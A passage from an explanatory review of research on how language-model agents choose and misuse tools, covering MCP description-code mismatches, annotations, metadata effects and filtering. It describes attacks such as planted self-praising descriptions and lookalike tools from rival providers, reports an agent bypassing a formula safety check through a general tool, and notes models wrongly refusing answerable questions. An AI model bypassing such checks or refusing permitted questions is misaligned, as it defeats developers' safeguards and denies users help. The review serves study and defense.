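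The studies also differ on whether correcting these errors must make a model less useful. Yin and colleagues reduced their trained model's error rate from 100% to 71.4% by teaching it to prefer honest refusals, but its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this as a trade-off with no known solution. Rebalancing changed results on ACEBench only slightly, which suggests that correcting structural alignment need not involve this trade-off, although nobody has tried rebalancing on the model Yin and colleagues trained.

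There seem to be no published SABEval results for the leading commercial models of 2026. The nearest evidence is in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), which used BFCL cases where every available tool was irrelevant. A group of leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly called no tool in 80.2% of cases on average, compared with 62.5% for open models. The stronger models still called irrelevant tools in about one case in five. The test did not control for fit, so it cannot show how many of those calls structural alignment caused.

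*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.5, and reports that it made unnecessary calls and also missed useful ones. Some recent models therefore still have trouble judging when to use a tool. The paper examines whether a tool is needed, not whether it is suitable, and it is unknown whether these models share this particular bias.

SABEval also stops at the first call. An agent that checks the Nintendo store may notice from the result that it has the wrong platform and tell the user, but one that transfers money instead of issuing a refund has already moved the money by the time it sees a result.

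### When the model expects a different name

Small models also make mistakes when a suitable tool is available but has an unfamiliar name. If the shop had named its refund tool `rp_v2`, a model might call `issue_refund`, which doesn't exist. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to naming habits that models learn in training. Its method, PA-Tool, renames tools and their inputs to suit the model but doesn't change their descriptions.

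PA-Tool asks the model to propose 32 names from a description. For each proposal, it counts how many of the others are nearly identical, meaning that they differ by single-character edits totaling at most 20% of the length of the longest proposal. Lee and colleagues call this count "peakedness" and take a high count as a sign that the name is familiar to the model. The proposal with the highest count becomes the new name. For example, `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into decorative lettering, became `ascii_converter`.

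On RoTBench, a benchmark of tool use, the new names raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 58.1% to 68.6%. They also helped models recognize when no tool was suitable. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6% on the part of the MetaTool benchmark that tests this. However, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse on MetaTool tasks that required several tools.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini classify Llama 3.1 8B's errors on MetaTool tasks that had a suitable tool, to see which mistakes had become rarer.

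| Error type | What the model does | Reduction with PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Schema misalignment | Calls a plausible tool that does not exist | 80.0% |
| Functional confusion | Picks a real tool with a similar function, such as `send_sms` for an email | 24.0% |
| Context understanding | Picks an unrelated tool, such as `create_user` to delete an account | 18.8% |

The largest reduction is in the least dangerous type of error, calls to tools that do not exist. Such a call fails without doing anything, whereas an agent that texts someone instead of emailing them has already sent the message. The 80% figure also did not hold on the more realistic retail tasks of τ-Bench, where an agent talks to simulated customers. Schema misalignment errors there fell only from 115 to 98, and the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

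A developer can prevent a model from inventing tool names by restricting its output to the names on the list. Lee and colleagues found that this could make a model worse at recognizing when no tool was suitable. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at this fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though "None" was an allowed answer, perhaps because the restriction nudged it toward naming a tool. Both Llama models improved under the same restriction.

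It is less certain that familiarity explains PA-Tool's gains. Lee and colleagues support that explanation by showing that peakedness rises when a model trains repeatedly on a set of tool names. But the new names may also help because they are clearer. Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names without knowing which was which. They found the new names easier to understand in 52% of their responses and the old ones in 10%. On one MetaTool task, names generated by Qwen2.5-7B also gave Llama 3.1 8B most of the improvement that Llama's own names did. Clearer names could explain this, but so could habits the two models share from training on similar text.

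Whichever explanation is right, larger models gain less from the new names. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in choosing a tool on RoTBench fell from 75.2% to 74.3%. GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 79.1% to 82.9% on the same test, and from 72.2% to 84.3% on MetaTool tasks that required more than one tool.

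## How often do tool descriptions misstate what the tool does?

The models that called a Nintendo tool for a PlayStation question did so despite an accurate description. A model can also call a tool that doesn't do what it expects because the description is wrong, even if it reads the description correctly and reasons well from it. Researchers have compared descriptions with code in thousands of tools and have tested whether rewriting the descriptions helps.

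### When the description and the code disagree

Shi and colleagues, who separate what the model can read about a tool (D) from its code (C), call a mismatch between the two description-code inconsistency (DCI). Their definition compares the tool's functionality, F, and its effects on the environment, E:

DCI(T) = (F_claim ≠ F_act) or (E_act ⊈ E_claim)

"Claim" marks what the description D leads a reader to expect, and "act" marks what the code C does. The functionality has to match exactly, but the actual effects only have to fall within the declared ones. If a description says the tool writes a log file and the code never does, the effects are still consistent.

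Four subtypes concern functionality and three concern effects. Shi and colleagues illustrate all seven with a tool that searches files.

| Subtype | Condition | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | F_claim ⊂ F_act | "Search local files by name." | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | F_act ⊂ F_claim | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
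| Misclaimed functionality | F_claim and F_act have nothing in common | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | D does not determine a single F_claim | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | An undeclared effect costs more than a set threshold | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
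| State mutation | An undeclared effect changes stored state | "Search local files by name." | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | An undeclared effect sends sensitive data outside | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

Misclaimed functionality leads most directly to a category mistake, such as an agent deleting a file when it believes it is searching. Overclaiming can also be serious, because the missing feature can be a safeguard. One real tool submits orders to an exchange immediately, although according to its description the user must approve each order first. Other real cases include a weather tool that looks up exchange rates and a PDF converter, described as local, that uploads the user's file to an outside service.

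Developers may leave a description out of date or describe features they have not built yet. The subtypes can overlap. For instance, the unmentioned refund in the shop's `cancel_order` could count as undeclared functionality or as a state mutation.

### How DCIChecker finds inconsistencies

To look for DCI on a large scale, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which reads a tool's code without running it. It works in four steps:

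1. It finds the tools in a server's code by searching for four common ways of registering a tool in Python, and extracts each tool's name, schema and description.
2. It collects the code behind each tool. It starts from the function that runs first and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that are likely to have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions.
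3. It asks a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two opposite questions about the same material: whether the description and the code are consistent, and whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a subtype, if there is one, and reasons.
4. If the two answers differ, even only on the subtype, a third prompt weighs the reasons and decides.

The opposite questions are there because the wording of a question affects the model's answer. Shi and colleagues checked 400 pairs of descriptions and code by hand. They measured precision, the share of flagged pairs that were really inconsistent, and recall, the share of inconsistent pairs that DCIChecker flagged.

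| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether the pair is consistent | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Ask only whether the pair is inconsistent | 78.8% | 100% |
| Ask both and settle disagreements | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The two answers disagreed on 38% of these pairs, so the third prompt often decided the result.

Three levels of code seem to be enough for most tools, because the project's own code ended within two levels in about 85% of the tools whose calls the researchers traced. But DCIChecker cannot follow a request into a remote service. For example, if a payment company's system emails the customer whenever a shop issues a refund, the shop's code would not show it.

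### What the 9.93% means

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) from 2,214 Python servers as having descriptions inconsistent with their code. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share was 11.2%. Of the servers, 35% had at least one inconsistent tool.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of flagged cases. The three other kinds of functional mismatch made up 39.8%, and the three kinds of undeclared side effect made up 24.8%. Shi and colleagues counted each case only under its main subtype, although some had more than one. For example, they classify the order tool under both overclaimed functionality and state mutation. The proportion of flagged tools with undeclared side effects may therefore be higher than 24.8%.

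DCIChecker's errors also affect the total. The hand-checked set contained 200 pairs it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Reviewers found 8 false alarms among the flagged pairs and 5 missed cases among the passed pairs. In the full dataset, passed pairs outnumber flagged pairs by about eight to one, so missed cases matter much more there than in the hand-checked set.

If the same error rates hold throughout, about 1,830 of the flagged tools are in fact inconsistent and DCIChecker missed about 380 others. That gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with a description, and lowers recall from 97.5% to about 83%. The estimate of missed cases is based on only five tools, so sampling error alone could put the total between about 11% and 16%.

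DCIChecker probably missed some vague descriptions. Shi and colleagues made 40 artificial examples of each subtype, and it caught only 26 for ambiguous functionality, compared with at least 38 for every other subtype.

An agent's risk depends on which servers it uses, since the 8% of servers with three or more inconsistent tools had 60% of the inconsistencies. Shi and colleagues counted every tool equally, regardless of how often agents call it. If widely used tools have better descriptions, inconsistencies will affect a smaller share of calls than of tools.

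### Missing and confusing descriptions

A description can mislead an agent without being false. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of defects in 10,831 MCP servers they had collected by March 2025. They call these defects "smells", after the programmers' term for signs of poor code. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, compared each tool's description with its code and sorted the problems it found into 18 types. The table regroups most of these types by how they could mislead an agent.

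| Problem | Types of defect, with number of cases |
|---|---|
| The description is false | Wrong meaning for an input (3,449); behavior that the code lacks (572); wrong type for an input (203); behavior that contradicts the code (72) |
| Something is missing | What the tool returns (3,093); when to use it (2,972); what an input is for (1,285); part of what the code does (931); side effects (773) |
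| The description is unclear | Confusing account of the function (3,572); confusing account of when to use it (1,583); unclear limits (1,137) |
| There is too much text | Irrelevant details (2,904); too many technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); repetition (154) |

When tool descriptions are outright false, they most often misstate what an input means. For example, a description might say that an amount is in dollars when the code treats it as cents.

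The most common defect was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. Wang and colleagues report this as 73% of their collection, which is the number of cases divided by the number of servers. Because they seem to have counted problems tool by tool, the figure doesn't mean that 73% of servers have the defect. The counts are better evidence of which defects are common than of how many tools have them.

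The two studies also disagree about what developers get wrong most often. Shi and colleagues found that overclaiming was the most common inconsistency, while Wang and colleagues found that descriptions more often omitted behavior the code has than claimed behavior it lacks. The studies used different models, definitions and collections of servers, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

Smaller samples suggest that developers usually get the required format right but often leave out other information. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 working servers and found no fatal errors in their schemas, and all but seven tools had a description. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that all 1,856 tools in its sample had a name, a description and an input schema, but only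 234 had an output schema, and only 7% of the descriptions gave any security guidance.

### Does it help to rewrite descriptions from the code?

Wang and colleagues showed that a better description makes a model more likely to choose a tool over equivalent ones, but a tool can be chosen more often without the agent completing more tasks. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, measured task success directly. Their system, also called TRUSTDESC, discards the developer's description and generates a new one from the code. They designed it to stop attackers from planting instructions or exaggerated claims in descriptions, but it can correct honest errors too. It has three stages:

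1. SliceMin finds the code that belongs to the tool and uses a model to remove any parts that the tool can never reach.
2. DescGen has a model write a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code. It first removes the programmers' comments and shortens long names, so that misleading wording in the code has less influence.
3. DynVer turns each testable statement in the draft into a task and has an agent carry it out with the real tools. A model then reads the log and judges whether the statement was true. The system corrects or removes false statements.

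Two Excel tools show why the system both trims the code and tests the draft. `create_chart` uses a shared function that can change a chart's style, but never passes it a style. When the unused code was left in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly concluded that the tool offered custom styles. Trimming the code was not enough for `apply_formula`. According to the draft, the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula, but a test run without the sign produced an error, so DynVer changed the description to require it.

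Ye and colleagues tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks with 52 tools from 12 servers. The same agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, attempted every task with each set of descriptions.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Tasks completed | Cost per description | Time per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools' developers | 175 (84.1%) | | |
| TRUSTDESC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 187 (89.9%) | $0.106 | 52.0 seconds |
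| TRUSTDESC with Gemini 3 Flash | 184 (88.5%) | $0.013 | 25.7 seconds |
| TRUSTDESC with GPT-5.2 | 179 (86.1%) | $0.067 | 97.3 seconds |
| TRUSTDESC with gpt-oss-120b | 180 (86.5%) | None (run locally) | 36.3 seconds |

Average success rose modestly, from 84.1% to 87.7%. The test may slightly favor the generated descriptions. For each tool, a model wrote two tasks from the original description and two from the generated one, so some tasks may depend on features that only the generated description mentions and that users might rarely ask for.

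The new descriptions were cheap to produce and use. At the Gemini 3 Flash price, writing new descriptions for all 19,200 tools in Shi and colleagues' dataset would cost about $250, if those tools are similar in size. On tasks that the agent completed with every set of descriptions, the new ones raised its running costs by 0.3% on average and cut the time by 1.7%.

Generated descriptions can also reveal restrictions that the developer never documented. `apply_formula` rejects certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't mention this. When a task called for one of these formulas, the agent tried the tool, got an error, and then bypassed the check by writing the same formula with a general tool that didn't have it. With the generated description, the agent declined the task before calling any tool.

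TRUSTDESC needs access to the source code, which rules out many remote tools, and currently supports only Python and TypeScript. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random for their test and had to drop eight that were remote or required a paid account. They also assume that the code isn't malicious. TRUSTDESC's final stage runs the tools, so a developer would need a safe test environment before using it on a tool like `transfer_funds`.

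DynVer is also weaker against omissions than against false statements. It tests the draft's statements using a log of the agent's calls and their results. If the draft leaves out a hidden effect, such as a report to an analytics service, there is no statement to test, and the effect may not appear in the results either. Success on the 208 tasks doesn't measure omissions, because an agent can complete a task while causing an undisclosed effect.

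### Can a client rely on MCP's annotations?

MCP's annotations put some of the same information in a form that software can read. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the four annotations that the protocol added in March 2025. The last column gives plausible values for the shop's `refund_payment`, assuming it sends money through an outside payment company.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | `refund_payment` |
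|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads data and has no side effects. | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool performs irreversible actions. | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has the same effect as making it once. | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with external services beyond the server's direct control. | True |

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Trusting the server rules out deliberate lies but not mistakes, since an honest developer can forget to update an annotation as easily as a description.

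Many developers don't set these annotations at all. The largest count is in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) queried every remote server in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and got tools from 4,838 of them. One publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four annotations on every one, so the table also gives the result without that publisher.

| Sample | Tools | With at least one annotation |
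|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

These figures show how often developers set annotations, but not whether the annotations are correct. There seems to be no published study that checks all four against the code. The nearest evidence is from Yao and colleagues, who had AI models read the code of tools sampled from 1,000 repositories and identify the destructive ones. A tool counted as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

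They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step of their own, and that another 20% have only the annotation. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 43% to 88% and 6% to 44%. Trofimov and Novikov's census also suggests that many destructive tools are not annotated as destructive. Only 3.1% of the tools in the census had that annotation, whereas 21% of the tools were destructive in 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full, though the two samples are not directly comparable.

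A missing annotation should do little harm if the client follows MCP's defaults, which treat an unannotated tool as destructive. An annotation that wrongly marks a destructive tool as safe is worse, because the tool may then run without the user's approval. Yao and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if applications asked the user before running any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. It would happen in 5.4% of pairings between a destructive tool and an application, and in at least 10.6% when they included destructive tools that their search program had missed.

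However, some of those annotations may be correct. Two people checked a sample of the AI models' labels, and whenever they disagreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive, the models had labeled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless.

Even accurate annotations are coarse. `destructiveHint` has the same value for a tool that cancels one order and one that deletes every order in the shop. Most applications also currently ignore it. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and development kits and found that 39 handled a call the same way whether or not the tool was annotated as destructive.

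## What decides the choice when several tools look alike?

Even with accurate descriptions, a model still has to choose when several tools do the same job. Suppose the shop connects its agent to two email servers, each with a tool that sends messages. The choice matters if one tool sends from the wrong account or can't copy in a second recipient. In experiments, models often choose for reasons that have little to do with such differences.

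### Inputs count for more than names

In their study of tool metadata, Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email` in public MCP registries, with 78 different sets of inputs among them. To test whether such differences affect a model's choice, they ran an experiment in August and September 2026 with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

The five tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, reporting an issue in a code repository, placing an order, and opening a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code. Each task had 50 requests, none of which named a server or a tool. The model received a request and two, three or five tools that differed in one part of their metadata. The researchers recorded which tool it called but did not run any of them. They rotated the list so that each tool appeared equally often in every position.

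They analyzed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard way of studying how people choose among options:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Y is the position of the tool that the model chose. Each tool's score is βx + γ. Here x is 1 if the tool has the more common version of a name or schema, or the fuller version of a description, and 0 otherwise, while γ depends on the tool's position in the list. The probability that the model chooses a tool is that tool's exponentiated score divided by the sum of all the tools' exponentiated scores. Everything else about the tools is the same and cancels out, so the formula separates the effect of the metadata from the effect of the order.

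The table summarizes the results with three tools. There were 30 combinations of model and task, because the pull requests came in two wordings. Some totals are below 30 because a few models' choices were too one-sided to yield a finite estimate.

| Part of the metadata | Example of the two versions | Effects clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 19 of 29 |
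| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 |
| Description | One that explains the inputs, or one that only states the function | 21 of 30 |
| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` or `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 23 of 28 |

Schemas also had the largest effects. Among the clear effects, the median β for schemas was 3.82, which makes a tool about 46 times as likely to be chosen as a rival in an equally good position. The median for server names was 1.48, which makes a tool about four times as likely to be chosen.

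The models generally preferred tools with separate inputs to tools that bundle them into one. In the issue task, each of the five models chose a tool with separate fields for the owner, repository, title and text in at least 93% of trials.

The name of a single input could decide which tool the models chose. When one of two email tools had `recipient_id` in place of `to`, the models chose it in only 1% to 10% of trials. With `receiver` in place of `to`, they chose it in 35% to 51% of trials, even though the word "receiver" never appeared in the requests. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests an internal identifier, while the user has supplied an email address. The effect almost disappeared when both tools carried the same short explanation of each input, so a developer can fix this problem with a few words.

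The wording of the user's request also affects the choice. Every model's preference for separate `owner` and `repo` inputs weakened when the request gave the repository as a single path, and Qwen's preference reversed. Models therefore seem to check how well a request fits a tool's inputs before they choose, and the same check causes their mistakes in structural alignment.

When two tools differed only in their names, the models usually chose by position in the list. In the order-placing task, all five models picked the first tool in at least 92% of such trials. An application that lists its servers in a different order could therefore send the same request to a different company. Position mattered less when the two email tools differed in all four parts of their metadata. The schema then had the largest effect in four of the five models.

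### When only one tool can meet the request

Either tool could meet the request in most of these comparisons, so the results show preferences rather than mistakes. In another test, Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an optional `cc` input, for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the tool with `cc` about half the time. When the request asked for one, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. A clear requirement can therefore override a strong tendency to pick the first tool.

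When the tool with `cc` also used the awkward input name `recipient_id`, Gemini and Qwen still chose it every time, but GPT, Claude and DeepSeek did so in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the other trials, the awkward name caused a real mistake: they chose the tool that could not send a copy.

The experiment used single requests in English, with the models' reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning might help a model notice that one tool lacks a `cc` input, but the experiment didn't test this.

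### Descriptions that advertise

A description can also include claims unrelated to what the tool does. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 258 requests from the BFCL benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. Each pair was run in both orders.

The most effective edit for the two models studied most closely combined several changes, including praise, claims of popularity and a usage example. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was about 11 to 1. Adding one sentence that praised the tool and urged its use produced a ratio of more than 7 to 1 in both models.

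Across all ten models in the study, that sentence alone beat the original by more than the combined edit did. The models correctly used the praised tool in 82% of cases and the original in 7%, compared with 56% and 18% for the combined edit. Other claims worked only on some models. Calling a tool actively maintained gave it an advantage of about 4 to 1 with GPT-4.1 but less than 2 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B.

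None of this affected accuracy much, since the two tools were identical. GPT-4.1 used at least one of them correctly in about 81% of cases whether or not the descriptions differed. But the same sentence would presumably also lead models to choose a worse tool, because they cannot check such a claim. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording would be only a partial remedy. They suggest also giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in earlier use.

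### The right name from the wrong provider

MCP lets two servers use the same tool name. The shop's payment company and its accounting service could both offer a `refund_payment` tool, and a request meant for one could go to the other. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) calls this tool-provider misbinding and studies it as an attack, in which someone runs a server with a lookalike tool, but two honest developers could easily choose the same name.

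Their experiment used one task, fetching a dataset and storing it. The intended server offered a tool for this, and a second server offered a rival tool. The rival's name was either identical to the intended tool's or unrelated to it. Its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to claim official approval, and its inputs either suited the task or didn't. Combining these options gave twelve conditions. Each of five agents, built on different models, ran 50 times in each condition, five times for each of ten wordings of the request.

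The table covers five of the conditions. The first figure in each cell is how often the agent called the wrong provider's tool, and the second is how often it asked the user or declined to choose. In the remaining trials it called the intended tool.

| What the rival tool shared | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
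| Name and description | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Name and suitable inputs | 12% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 60% / 22% | 40% / 0% | 28% / 0% |
| Description and suitable inputs | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 22% / 0% |
| All three | 100% / 0% | 6% / 94% | 84% / 16% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

A shared name alone rarely caused an error. The inputs made a large difference, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. With the same name and description, the average rate of wrong calls rose from zero to 78% when the inputs also suited the task.

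When all three features matched, the model had almost no way to tell the tools apart, so a random choice would have been wrong about half the time. Something else must have raised the rates to 100%, and the order of the list is an obvious candidate. Anbiaee and colleagues do not include order among the factors they varied. The safest conclusion is that the models could not identify the provider, not that they preferred the rival. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but that could not help a model that could not match the tools to their providers.

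Claude Sonnet 5 responded with a question for the user in 94% of these cases. This is sensible when two tools look the same and a wrong choice could send money or data to a stranger, but users could find it tiresome to answer a question before every call.

Claims of official approval also influenced some of these newer models. One rival tool had an unrelated name and suitable inputs. When its description only copied the original tool's, DeepSeek V3 was the only model to choose it, in 22% of trials. When the description also included claims of official approval, DeepSeek V3 chose it in 50% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%, Qwen3.7 Max in 20% and GPT-5.4 in 4%.

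Anbiaee and colleagues propose a provider-bound identity for each tool. They would add a verified provider to the tool's metadata and have the software around the model check it before a call runs. They mention signed lists of tools, permanent identifiers tied to a provider, and hashes of schemas, which are short fingerprints that reveal any change. The shop could then specify that refunds go only through its payment company, and the software would refuse a refund call to any other server, however convincing its tool looked.

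They have not tested the proposal. A verified identity would establish who runs a tool but not what the tool does, so the payment company's own description could still be wrong. Somebody must also decide which provider is responsible for which job.

The prefixes that MCP recommends for duplicate names are a weaker measure. Li and colleagues put the server's name in front of every tool name, and the models they tested still often picked whichever tool came first. But none of the requests named a provider, so a prefix may work better when the user names one.

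### One description can affect another tool

MCP keeps servers from inspecting one another, but the model reads all their tool descriptions together. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCPXKIT* that one tool's description can therefore change how a model uses another tool, even if the model never calls the first. They focus on deliberate attacks, but an honest developer could cause a similar problem by writing "all amounts are in cents" in an accounting tool's description, if the model then applied the rule to `refund_payment`.

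Descriptions had a milder influence in Li and colleagues' email task, which involved no attacker. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were more likely to choose a tool with a fuller description when only a minority of its rivals had one. When most of the tools had fuller descriptions, this advantage disappeared, and Gemini favored the tool with the brief description. A description's effect therefore depends on what other developers have written.

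A tool can make answers worse even when the question doesn't require one. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly. When the researchers added one related but unnecessary tool, such as a lookup service for astronomical data, the figure fell to 63.5%.

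Mistaken calls explain only part of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in 76% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% while calling the tool in only 7.8% of cases. When asked about an instrument it had previously named correctly, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised accuracy by up to 45.6 percentage points, but some models then used the tool less often when it was needed.

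### Showing only the next tool

If extra tools distract a model, an application could hide them. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) propose Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), which shows the model only the tool it needs next. CMTF relies on tool contracts like those in their *Contract2Tool*, but uses them to determine which tools the model can see.

In their example, a user asks to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The calendar has tools to search for, read, create, update and delete events. CMTF works as follows:

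1. It lists what is already known (the date, a description of the event and the new time) and sets the goal, which is an updated event.
2. It finds every tool whose requirements are met. `search_events` qualifies, but `update_event` doesn't, because it requires an event's identifier.
3. It adds what each of these tools would produce to what is known, and repeats the search from there until it finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal. Here the sequence is `search_events` and then `update_event`.
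4. It shows the model the first tool in the sequence and hides the rest. The model still fills in the arguments.
5. After the call, it adds the event's identifier to what is known and starts again. This time the model sees only `update_event`.

The filter hides `create_event` and `delete_event` throughout because neither is on the shortest path to the goal, even though both are calendar tools. It hides `update_event` only until the agent is ready to use it.

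Babu and Iyer tested CMTF on 102 invented tasks involving calendars, email and files. The test used 100 tools, which returned prepared outputs instead of calling real services. The results are averages over Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two of Amazon's Nova 2 models. Token counts measure how much text the model had to process.

| What the model sees | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
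|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| The five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Every tool whose requirements are met | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| The next tool on the path (CMTF) | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest model, gained the most from CMTF, completing 94% of the tasks with it and 48% with every tool visible. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite completed all of the tasks either way, so some models can complete tasks like these even with 100 tools visible.

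The 99% is close to a best case. The researchers supplied accurate contracts, the current state and the goal of every task, which the filter could usually use to identify the right tool by itself, leaving the model only one to choose from. Scores with longer lists may also be too low, because an agent failed the task if it called a tool with no prepared output, even when it could have recovered. The wrong calls were rarely dangerous. With every tool visible, agents sent, changed or deleted something too early about three times in 100 tasks, and CMTF reduced this to zero.

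### The risk of hiding a tool the agent needs

Both keyword lists did worse than showing every tool, so a shorter list isn't always better. Some of the failures probably happened because the filter hid the right tool. For instance, a request to move an appointment shares few words with a tool that searches for events.

Hiding the right tool can't be the whole explanation. The filter that keeps every tool whose requirements are met should always keep the one needed next, yet it reached only 65%. This may be because it hides the tools for later steps. A model that can see `update_event` has a hint that it should search for the event first. Without that hint, `create_event` may look like the best way to put an appointment at 4 PM.

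Developers can also misjudge how well a shortlist works. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, point out that a long list drawn from a small catalogue will often include something useful by luck. If 5 tools out of 100 are relevant, a random list of 60 will contain at least one of them 99% of the time. They therefore compare a search program's success rate with that of random selection:

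BoR = log₂(P_observed / P_random)

BoR stands for "bits over random", and a score of zero means no better than chance. Most of the evidence comes from document search. A list also counts as successful if it contains any relevant tool, which isn't enough for an agent that must call two particular tools in order.

CMTF avoids guessing from keywords, but its results depend on the quality of its contracts. Suppose a customer of the shop wants to cancel an order and get the money back. If the contract for `cancel_order` mentions the automatic refund, the shortest path is that one call, and the filter never shows `refund_payment`, which would prevent the double refund. If the contract leaves the refund out, as the description does, the filter will find that the goal needs both tools and lead the agent to refund the customer twice.

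The filter can also fail to find any path, because a contract is incomplete or the application no longer has an accurate record of what is known. In the benchmark, the task then failed. Babu and Iyer suggest that a real application could ask the user, or show the model a few more tools when a call fails or the state is uncertain. They have not tested how much of the improvement would remain with these fallbacks.

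Hiding the right tool from an agent does more harm when a wrong one stays visible. The agent may use the wrong tool, especially if the tool's inputs fit the request, whereas with no tool at all it would have to stop. If the shop's filter hid `refund_payment` by mistake but left `transfer_funds` on the list, the agent might pay the customer by transfer.

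## What goes wrong when one tool's result or effect feeds another?

An agent with the right tools, each accurately described, can still go wrong when it uses several of them for one task. The result of one call often supplies the arguments for the next, and a call may change records that later calls rely on. Developers who test each tool separately won't find these mistakes. They could test every ordered pair of the shop's four tools, since there are only 12, but 150 tools make 22,350 pairs.

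### How a $25 order leads to a $2,525 refund

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to cancel a $25 order and return the money. The agent makes three calls.

| Call | What the agent believes | What happens | Total paid to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | The order's amount is 2500. | The tool returns 2500, in cents. | $0 |
| `cancel_order` | The order is cancelled and the refund is still due. | The tool cancels the order and refunds $25. | $25 |
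| `refund_payment`, amount 2500 | The customer gets back the price of the order. | The tool sends $2,500. | $2,525 |

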